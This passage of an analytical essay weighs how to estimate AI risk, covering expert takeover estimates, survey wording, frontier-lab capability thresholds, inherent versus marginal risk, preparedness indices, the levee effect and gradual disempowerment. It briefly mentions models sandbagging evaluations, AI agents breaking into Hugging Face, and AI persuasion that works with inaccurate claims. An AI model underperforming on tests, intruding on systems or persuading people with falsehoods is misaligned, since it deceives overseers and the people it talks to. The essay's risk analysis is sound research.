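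Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, has given different estimates of the risk depending on how society responds. In a November podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. In a series of lectures in Toronto a week earlier, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said there was a high risk of a takeover within three years, and something like an even chance if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow it down, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even then.

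Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals run the world and people can't stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require any deaths. Cappelen and colleagues don't count losing political control to AI as an existential catastrophe if people keep a good deal of freedom in their own lives. If AI systems governed the world but left people alone, Christiano's forecast would be correct, but humanity would have survived by Cappelen and colleagues' definition.

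Readers often see such figures without the definitions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Christiano at 46% in a passage about extinction risk. In the 2023 post where he gave that figure, he was estimating the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* does warn in the same passage that estimates are hard to compare, because experts often give no time limit, mean different things by "doom" and assume different responses from institutions.

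Reporters can also add a condition to an expert's estimate. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026). He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that he also said the danger doesn't come from present models. But Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, described the figure as the chance "without proper safeguards", a condition that doesn't appear in the words Fortune quotes. The added condition lets readers hope that proper safeguards would remove most of the danger, whereas without it they would naturally assume that the estimate already accounts for the safeguards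 Hubinger expects.

### How surveys word the question

Most surveys also leave society's response unstated. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question didn't specify how society would respond to those advances, so each researcher had to assume something. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

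In November 2026, Kauk put the same question to 241 language models (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is poor evidence about AI because the models were probably repeating what people had written. 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

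Kauk also made the models choose one main cause, and they chose the difficulty of controlling AI in 88% of answers and competition between developers in 10%. But a company may lose control of an AI because it is racing a competitor, and then neither cause is sufficient alone. Making respondents choose one cause creates the same problem as dividing the blame for an industrial accident.

One recent survey did specify society's response. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares told people at a Harvard book talk to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention" (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026), so the question was about something like default risk. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer was between 40% and 60% before the talk, about ten times the researchers' median, and between 60% and 80% afterwards.

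Factors other than the added assumption could explain part of the difference. The audience had chosen to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they answered more than two years after the researchers, in a period of rapid progress. They also picked from seven ranges instead of writing a number. Kestin and Soares could have isolated the assumption's effect by giving it to a random half of the audience.

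The 2023 survey gave different researchers different wordings of the question. The mean answer was 14.4% for the version limited to the next hundred years. For the version about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 19.4%. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Perhaps naming a particular cause made the outcome easier to imagine. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another round in 2024, after those of 2016, 2022 and 2023.

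Experts also disagree for reasons other than their different assumptions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Its survey found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. Some may never have considered what society would do, in which case their answers don't fit any of the four readings.

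### The case for a plain answer

A regulator either licenses a model or doesn't, and a parliament passes a bill or rejects it. They need to know whether a risk is high enough to act on, and a yes or no may be all they can use. They may not need an exact probability. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of destruction, but taking it would lose the equivalent of 0.1% of everything at stake. It is worth taking if the risk is above 0.2%. Of the five imaginary people in *AI Survival Stories*, only the strong optimist would decline. The moderate optimist, who puts the risk at about 6%, and the pessimist, who puts it at 66%, would both accept.

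This calculation depends on how much the precaution would reduce the risk, which nobody can tell from a yes-or-no answer. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is 66% likely whatever anyone does has no reason to take a precaution. Ana and Ben answer the question differently, but both believe that moderate regulation would cut the risk from 30% to 5%, so they have the same reason to prefer it over carrying on as now.

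A plain answer can also alert the public. Researchers had given estimates of 10% or 20% for years without much public reaction. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post had over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and it spread further after Hubinger supported it. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for other senators for the following week. Axios notes that researchers can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane or a drug. The public's alarm seems reasonable either way, because people also have good reason to avoid a plane when they are very unsure whether it will crash.

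Some statements avoid the ambiguity by focusing on what to do. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% can both sign it. Kestin and Soares cite a poll from that July in which 70% of American voters agreed with the statement.

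A bare yes or no can affect the risk itself, because some people will take "yes" to mean that nothing can be done, or "no" to mean that nothing needs to be done. Ben answers no because he expects society to respond well. If his answer reassured so many people that society became as unlikely to respond as Ana fears, the risk would rise from 5.5% to 22%. Ana's "yes" might instead lower the risk by prompting society to respond, in which case people would probably remember her warning as a false alarm.

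People who warn about AI can say how they assume society will respond without making the warning much longer or weaker. Christiano opened his Toronto lectures by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and he needed only one more sentence to say how high the risk would be if nobody slowed down.

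## Measuring hazard and preparedness separately

Anyone estimating how risky AI would be under a particular response, as Christiano did in Toronto, has to judge both what the systems can do and how well people would cope. AI companies have worked for several years on testing their models for dangerous abilities. Attempts to score a country's ability to cope with AI are newer, but public health specialists had already scored countries' ability to cope with pandemics, and COVID-19 tested those scores.

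### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example by guiding a novice through making a known pathogen. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety policies. These policies all set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for new safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on such policies.

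Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers question a model about five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release. They use a version that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. OpenAI treats the result as a lower limit on the model's abilities, since someone may later find a better way to draw them out. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case, OpenAI would either change the test or assume a cautiously high estimate of what the model can do.

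Testers get close to measuring the hazard alone by removing the model's refusals. But they still need to specify whom the model is helping, just as toxicologists have to specify which animal they test a poison on. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons if it would give novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Suppose 5 in 100 such novices could finish a set of practice laboratory tasks with the old tools and 20 in 100 could do so with the model. The model would then raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but that figure would apply only to people with that training, and the increase might be close to zero for professors of virology.

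Some thresholds measure the organisation using a model as well as the model itself. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches one threshold when people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. The company expects this speed-up to come from models integrated into researchers' work, not from a model alone. The same model could therefore fail to reach the threshold in a badly organised laboratory.

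Test results can also be ambiguous. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets Californian and European law. The framework acknowledges that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. When OpenAI has been unable to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as over the threshold as a precaution.

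Even a perfect capability test would not measure risk. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that assessors need to know the conditions in which a model will operate. Makers of self-driving cars already specify these conditions, such as the roads and weather a car can handle, and Khlaaf wants AI developers to do the same.

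In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the risk from an AI system's abilities with a method that engineers use for nuclear plants. Assessors trace each path from something the system can do to a harm in society, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. Because there is little past data, they choose from broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. They also have to write down their assumptions, so a critic can see whether a low estimate rests on the model's limited abilities or on confidence that the police would prevent the harm.

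### Inherent and residual risk

The State of Tennessee's *Inherent and Residual Risk* compares inherent risk to the water above a filter and residual risk to the smaller amount that gets through. The filter represents what managers have done to reduce the risk.

The standard objection to measuring inherent risk is that nobody has ever observed it. Jack Jones, who created a widely used method for quantifying information risk, points out in FAIR Institute's *A Solution for Measuring Inherent Risk* that no real setting has ever had zero controls. If people have to guess the inherent risk, any residual risk they derive from it is also a guess. FAIR Institute's *Inherent Risk vs. Residual Risk Explained in 90 Seconds* gives the example of a company with no door locks and no checks on the people it hires. Almost any risk at such a company would look high, so the estimate provides little information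 about the particular danger. The concept is more than a century old, according to IRMSA's *Inherent Risk*, and some prominent specialists now call it "confected nonsense".

One remedy is to work backwards from the current risk. In the FAIR Institute's *Using the FAIR Model to Measure Inherent Risk*, analysts measure the current risk, identify the most important controls, and then calculate what the risk would be without them. The result depends on which controls the analysts remove, but the method at least requires them to name those controls.

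Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model to mount an attack. The developer's safeguards stop 98% of them, and suppliers of dangerous materials, together with the police, independently stop 95% of the rest.

| Safeguards in place | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|
| None at all | 1,000 |
| Suppliers and police | 50 |
| Suppliers, police and developer | 1 |

A developer might report an inherent risk of 50 and a residual risk of 1, while somebody who took "inherent" literally would put the inherent risk at 1,000. Even the 50 is a little artificial, because if the developer removed its safeguards, more people might try, and the police would probably notice and respond.

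Google DeepMind uses both terms in its 2026 framework. To assess inherent risk, its staff compare a model's abilities with the thresholds, leaving out the company's mitigations. They then test the mitigations and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. They take police and hospitals as given, so their inherent risk is more like the 50 than the 1,000. This makes inherent risk easier to estimate, but it also means the risk isn't intrinsic to the model. If a country closed its public health laboratories, the inherent risk of every model could rise even though the models hadn't changed.

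Google DeepMind also considers society's defences when it recommends how well developers should protect a model's weights from theft. For models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, it thinks very strict security is probably not worth the lost innovation, because people could respond to a theft with automated defences and other adaptations. It notes that defences against some biological and chemical threats are hard to build, so a leak of a model that could help with them could be very damaging. It still recommends the same level of security, because it thinks the people such a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it.

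Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to reporting the absolute risk that remains after its mitigations. OpenAI also bases its release decisions on this residual risk. Residual risk is the figure that matters to the public, but it combines the model's abilities with the strength of the safeguards. A company could report the same residual risk for a weak model with poor safeguards and a powerful model with excellent ones, even though a single new way around the safeguards would allow far more harm with the powerful model.

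In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey published in June 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged each risk first assuming that organisations and governments kept to their existing practices, and then assuming that they adopted pragmatic mitigations. This approach starts from the present set of controls, as Jones recommends, so the experts did not have to imagine a world with none. Under existing practices, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years. With the mitigations, only five remained above 10%, though none fell below 5%.

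The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% under existing practices, and still above 10% with mitigations. They put the chance of one from competition between developers at 16.6%, and below 10% with mitigations. They seem to think society can reduce both risks, but not to a safe level. Saeri and colleagues warn that these figures are beliefs, not measured frequencies. A catastrophe could also mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which are very different in scale, and some experts may have been thinking mainly of the financial losses.

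### Marginal risk

Instead of removing safeguards in imagination, one can ask what a new technology adds to the world as it is. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They were writing about models whose weights anyone can download, and they objected to studies that showed such a model could give dangerous information without checking whether a search engine could give it too. Their method has six steps:

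1. Name the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those tools and defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An analyst studying voice-cloning fraud, for instance, would first find out how often criminals already trick people by telephone and how often banks stop the payments. A cloned voice adds to the risk only if it deceives people whom an ordinary impostor would not, or lets one criminal make many more calls. If banks can stop the extra payments by calling customers back, much of the added risk will disappear.

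Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the method to two cases. They judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged the added risk considerable for non-consensual sexual images. They also found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of the steps. Their conclusion about software flaws applied to the models of early 2024. Two years later, the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face used previously unknown flaws.

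Because the method counts existing defences, it measures hazard and capacity together. The same model would have a higher marginal risk in a country whose banks never ring back than in one whose banks always do. The method suits a decision about whether to release a particular model, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the model is in itself.

The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose 5 in 100 novices can complete a dangerous task with ordinary tools, and each year's new model raises that number by 3. A developer that compares each model with the previous year's will always find a small increase, but after six years 23 in 100 novices can do the task. OpenAI's threshold avoids this problem by fixing its baseline at the tools of 2021. One of Anthropic's biological thresholds uses a world with only the best models of 2023 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative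 AI. These baselines become harder to test each year, because testers can stop volunteers from using AI during a test but can't remove what they have already learned from it.

Rival companies can also use each other's models as an excuse. Suppose there would be 10 attacks a year without AI, and 50 if attackers could use either of two equally capable models. Withdrawing one model would leave the number at 50, so each company could truthfully say its marginal risk is zero, even though the two models together cause 40 additional attacks a year. The earlier example of a plant with two faults, each enough to destroy it, has the same structure.

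Companies know about this difficulty and have set conditions on the argument:

| Company | How it can use marginal risk | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may relax its safeguards if a rival has released a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones | It must say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk |
| Google DeepMind | It may count the abilities and mitigations of other public models when judging residual risk | A governance body has to find the residual risk acceptable |
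| Anthropic | It may rely partly on a marginal argument when the risk from the whole industry is high | It must describe its rivals' models and the benefits of continuing, and its board must approve if the argument plays a major role |

Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. This helps governments judge how much danger the industry creates, since the marginal figure measures only the difference one company would make by stopping.

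### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) argue that developers rely too heavily on testing models and know too little about the countries where people will use them. They propose scoring a country's preparedness under three headings, and give examples for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks.

| Category | What it covers | Sample indicators for cyberattacks | Sample indicators for chemical and biological attacks |
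|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make harm more likely or worse | Reliance on internet banking, number of past attacks | Hospital beds per person, infant mortality, presence of terrorist groups |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding to a shock and recovering from it | Number of security professionals, speed of installing software fixes | Stockpiles of medicines, training for emergency crews |
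| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce the risk over the longer term | Security standards for essential services, training of new specialists | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

Their idea of vulnerability is broader than the one disaster researchers use. A country counts as more vulnerable if terrorist groups are active there or weapons materials are easy to obtain, but these are facts about the attackers and their means, so they belong under hazard. Hospital beds could also be counted as coping capacity.

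Gandhi and colleagues noticed the overlap with coping capacity and considered removing it by defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response. They thought this definition was precise but too difficult to use in practice, so they set it aside. Inherent risk presents much the same difficulty. Nobody has observed a country that did nothing in an emergency, just as nobody has observed a company with no locks.

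They tried the framework on Australia, using public data. They didn't calculate an overall score because they had no ideal level of resilience to compare it with and hadn't collected the same data for other countries. Their firmest suggestions were that Australia might improve its medical stockpiles, its screening of materials for chemical and biological weapons, its training for attacks with such weapons, and the government's computer security.

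Several of the Australian indicators seem to contradict one another:

- An international index puts Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024.
- The Global Health Security Index ranks its health system's capacity fifth in the world, but it has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.
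- The same index ranks it second for controls on dangerous research, with a score of only 50%, and notes that sellers of synthetic DNA do not have to screen orders.

An index that gives credit for having a strategy can rate a country highly even if its departments ignore the strategy. A country can also rank second in the world at something that every country does badly. Some indicators are hard to interpret. In Australia, 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees reported cyber incidents, compared with an OECD average of 19.5%. Australian businesses may suffer more attacks than businesses elsewhere, or they may be better at noticing them.

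Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use such scores to decide how strict a model should be in a given country. A model with some ability to attack computers might need less attention where cyber defences are strong. This would work for accidents and local crimes, but a criminal in a well-defended country can use the same model to attack a hospital in a poorly defended one. The developer would then need the score for the victim's country, but doesn't know who the victim will be.

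The framework also leaves out the danger of losing control of AI, because nobody has yet worked out what to measure. That is the danger that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most. The framework does cover AI risks that society already has police, doctors and security engineers to handle.

### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

Several of the Australian figures come from the Global Health Security Index, which was tested by the COVID-19 pandemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first edition in October 2019, a few weeks before the first known cases of the disease. It rated 195 countries' readiness for epidemics on a scale of 0 to 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

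By the end of 2021, each of these countries had reported more than 2,000 COVID-19 deaths per million people. New Zealand, which ranked 35th on the index, had reported about 10 per million. Early studies suggested that the mismatch between rankings and outcomes extended beyond these countries. In 2020 Abbey and colleagues found that the index did not predict how well OECD countries had done against the virus, and Aitken and colleagues found that countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths.

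Reported deaths are a poor measure of how well a country coped because rich countries have older populations and better records. If everyone in two countries caught a virus that kills 2% of infected people over 65 and 0.05% of everyone else, the country with the larger share of people over 65 would have the higher death rate, even if both coped equally well.

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
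| Share of people over 65 | 20% | 4% |
| Share of the population that dies | 0.44% | 0.13% |
| Share of those deaths that officials record | 90% | 20% |
| Recorded deaths per million people | 3,960 | 256 |

The rich country appears to have done 15 times worse, although both failed completely to stop the virus and had equally good treatment.

Later studies that corrected for these differences reached different results. A 2022 study of 177 countries in The Lancet adjusted for age and other factors, and still found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection or death among the infected. Trust was a better predictor, with fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and one another. In 2023 Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for age and measured excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. They found fewer excess deaths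 in countries with higher scores on the index, although the United States had still done much worse than its score suggested. Two of the people behind the index, Jennifer Nuzzo and Jessica Bell, co-wrote the study, so independent replication would be useful, though their involvement is no reason to dismiss the result.

The early verdict that the index was worthless therefore went too far, but a high score did not guarantee a good outcome. Such an index mostly records what a country could do, such as test for a new virus or trace people's contacts. It can't measure whether leaders will use these abilities or whether the public will cooperate. Countries with high scores are also mostly rich, and wealth may have helped them in ways unrelated to epidemic planning.

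An index of readiness for AI would be even harder to check. Researchers could test the pandemic index because nearly every country faced the same virus within a few months. If AI causes many smaller incidents, researchers may be able to compare how countries handle them, but how well a country handles fraud or hacking may not predict how it would handle something much worse.

### When nothing goes wrong

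A good outcome may mean that the hazard was small or that the preparation was good, but people often judge preparations by their outcomes. Paladin Risk, an Australian consultancy, describes asking managers how they know a control works and being told that nothing has happened. Successful preparation can also make the danger look imaginary and the effort look wasted, which is sometimes called the preparedness paradox.

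We can still learn something when no trouble occurs. Suppose we start with no idea whether a hazard is large or small, or whether a country has prepared well, and that trouble is likely only if the hazard is large and the preparation is poor.

| Hazard | Preparation | Chance beforehand | Chance of a quiet outcome | Chance after a quiet outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Good | 25% | 95% | 33% |
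| Large | Poor | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| Small | Good | 25% | 95% | 33% |
| Small | Poor | 25% | 95% | 33% |

The chance that the hazard was large falls from 50% to about 34%, and the chance that the preparation was good rises from 50% to about 66%. If we then learn that the country had prepared well, the chance of a large hazard returns to 50%, and we have learned nothing about the hazard. If we learn that it had prepared badly, the chance falls to 5%. Countries that prepared little therefore provide the best evidence about how large a hazard was.

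The best-known case is the Year 2000 problem. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments worked for years to find and fix the affected programs. The research firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at between $300 billion and $600 billion, and the United States spent about $100 billion.

Few serious failures followed. Some British shops could not take card payments for several days at the end of December 1999, because their machines checked dates a few days ahead and could not process those in 2000. An American system for processing spy satellite images broke down at midnight. At a hospital in Sheffield, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a Down's syndrome test. Nobody noticed the mistake for months, so a count of problems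 reported in the first week of January would have missed one of the worst failures.

Italy, South Korea and Russia had done much less than the United States. Russia reportedly spent about $200 million, a five-hundredth of the American figure. The US State Department was worried enough to let non-essential embassy staff leave Russia and three of its neighbours before the new year. None of these countries had a disaster either. The Australian economist John Quiggin later argued that much of the spending elsewhere had been wasted, noting that many American schools and small businesses had also done little and come to no great harm.

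By the reasoning in the table, this is good evidence that the hazard was smaller than many people had feared. But it doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had prepared. Russians and Italians used software from companies such as Microsoft and IBM, which had corrected their products for customers everywhere, so both countries benefited from preparations made elsewhere. Countries that started late could also copy methods that others had paid to develop. Russia depended less on computers than the United States did, so the same faults would have done less damage there.

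The comparison is more useful for judging whether the last part of the spending was worthwhile. The main software companies had already corrected their products, so Italy seems to have lost little by not checking every remaining machine. Its businesses could wait for something to break and then repair it, which is often cheaper. Waiting works only for faults that people notice quickly and can reverse, so it would not have worked for the pregnant women in Sheffield.

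Setting an uncorrected computer's clock forward to 2000 gave engineers better evidence of the Y2K hazard than anyone could get from the eventual outcome. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in Michigan in 1997, the security system shut down and would not let anybody out. Such tests showed that many uncorrected systems would fail, but not how quickly people would have repaired thousands of systems that failed on the same morning, or how far the failures would have spread from one company to another.

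## How a technology changes society's capacity to manage it

Separating hazard from capacity works well when one can change without affecting the other. Chrysler's engineers, for example, could set a clock forward without changing how good the company was at repairs. But a technology may also overwhelm the people responsible for controlling it, or give them better tools, and then an estimate that holds capacity fixed will be wrong.

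### The levee effect

Gilbert White, a geographer who studied American floods, wrote in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that floods are acts of God, "but flood losses are largely acts of man." He thought that in most places the floods themselves had changed little while people had moved into their path. People had also narrowed some river channels, which made ordinary floods rise higher.

White objected to treating engineering works as the only answer to floods, but he didn't oppose levees. He gave New Orleans, which carried on business behind one, as an example of wise adjustment. Later researchers used the name "levee effect" for one way protection can backfire. People behind a levee see fewer floods, so more of them build there and fewer prepare. A flood that gets over the levee then does more damage.

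Suppose a river floods 200 houses one year in ten and ruins them all. The town builds a levee that keeps out every flood except one that has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year.

| | Houses | Yearly chance of a flood | Houses lost in a flood | Average lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 200 | 1 in 10 | 200 | 20 |
| New levee | 200 | 1 in 100 | 200 | 2 |
| After the town grows | 2,000 | 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 20 |

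Once the town has grown tenfold, the average loss is back to its original level, and a single flood is ten times as destructive. The levee may still have been worth building, because 1,800 more families have had homes by the river, perhaps for decades.

*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* measured this kind of growth across the United States. It found that building on floodplains had accelerated in connection with levees, but that legislation had since reversed the acceleration, so the effect is not inevitable. The link is hard to interpret because a town that is already growing has more reason to build a levee. Researchers know less about how people react when protection fails. According to *The failed-levee effect*, only a few studies have examined how past floods change where people settle.

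Some levees clearly help. Scientific American's *Levees and the illusion of Flood Control* reports that the river at Winona, Minnesota, rose above flood stage in 10 of the 26 years after the city completed its levee. The writer, who admits to some bias, expects the savings to cover the levee's cost eventually. But 26 years is a short test, because the floods that matter most are rare. A flood with a 1 in 100 chance each year has only a 23% chance of occurring in that time, so most towns would not see one in their levee's first 26 years.

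### Direct and indirect effects

We can write risk as R(H, C(H)), where H is the amount of hazard and C(H) is capacity, which itself depends on the hazard. When the hazard increases slightly, the risk changes by

dR/dH = ∂R/∂H + (∂R/∂C) × (dC/dH)

The term ∂R/∂H is the direct effect, or how much risk would rise per unit of hazard if capacity stayed the same. The indirect effect is (∂R/∂C)(dC/dH), the change in risk per unit of capacity times the change in capacity per unit of hazard. More capacity lowers risk, so ∂R/∂C is negative. If the hazard also reduces capacity, dC/dH is negative too, so the product is positive and adds to the risk. If the hazard leads people to build capacity, dC/dH is positive, so the product is negative and offsets some of the direct effect.

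Levees reduce the hazard by making floods rarer. But frequent floods keep people prepared, so preparedness falls too, which cancels part of the benefit. A full version of the formula would include exposure, which rises as people move into the protected area.

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 frauds a year and banks stop 95% of them, so 50 succeed. A new technology doubles the number of attempts. If the banks still stop 95%, 100 will succeed. If their staff can't keep up and stop only 90%, 200 will succeed. If the same technology helps the banks stop 97.5%, the number will stay at 50. Someone who looked only at the direct effect would predict 100 in every case. (The split between direct and indirect effects isn't unique, for the same reason that blame for an accident has no unique division.)

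### arXiv's limit on submissions

AI can overload an institution by giving it more to check. Researchers post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen them. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and moderators could deal individually with anyone who far exceeded it. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced that arXiv could no longer rely on that limit.

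| Month | Papers submitted |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 |

Submissions took eight years to double, then almost doubled again in the next two. Working the same total hours, moderators would have had half as long for each paper. The submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026.

Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month and three active papers at once. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were taking up much of the moderators' time with poor papers. As a result, good papers could wait days or weeks.

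The October figure, from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), was a record, but one month of data isn't enough to tell whether the limit works. October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. Without the limit, they might have risen faster. The limit may also have made the moderators' work easier if it kept out the worst papers. But it applies only to whoever submits a paper, so large teams can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out.

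arXiv had already tried narrower measures. It stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025, and in January 2026 it began requiring new authors to find an established author to endorse them. In May it announced year-long bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. So the institution has adapted, but at some cost to honest authors, since a researcher with three good papers must now hold one back. Boboris calls the new limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

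A weak paper in an archive does little harm. A court or benefits office that received twice as many AI-written claims would have the same difficulty, with more at stake.

### Gradual disempowerment

AI might also weaken the means by which people control institutions in the first place. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without any sudden AI takeover. Their argument has six claims:

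1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people will lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where these systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
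5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for instance when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and may be unable even to feed themselves.

AI could weaken society's capacity to manage it by making companies and governments less dependent on people. Workers have received about 60% of the American economy's income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them a reason to educate people and extend their rights. If AI did the work, companies could depend less on human customers, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits, and strikes would achieve nothing against employers who no longer needed the strikers.

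People might not notice at first that they are losing their say in how the economy develops, because they could be getting richer through investments or government payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

If this is right, AI reduces people's capacity to manage it. Elections, strikes and consumer boycotts would all become weaker as AI spread. Making each AI system do what its owner wants wouldn't solve the problem, because owners would still have reasons to replace people with AI.

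It is unclear how closely rights depend on economic need. Norway remains a democracy even though its government gets a large part of its revenue from oil and gas, but it was a democracy before it found them and it still needs its workers. Institutions may last for some time after the conditions that produced them have gone.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, so that in them society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect AI to replace them might likewise strike or demand new laws well before it does. The public alarm after Jacob Coxon's resignation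 from Anthropic shows that people can react to a danger that is still mostly in the future.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect it to become harder over time as companies that profit from AI use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, because workers have far more leverage while employers still need them. Jedlička doesn't think opposition will necessarily make things safe, either. He thinks fear of advanced AI might itself cause major social conflict.

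### Persuasion experiments

Resistance also depends on people being able to judge AI for themselves. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI and several groups of people persuade others. AI was better than professional canvassers at raising donations. In text conversations about British policy, it shifted people's agreement by 4.6 points more, on a 100-point scale, than debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

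AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the experimenters held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People were hardly any more likely to suspect lies when more of the claims were false. Among people the experimenters contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

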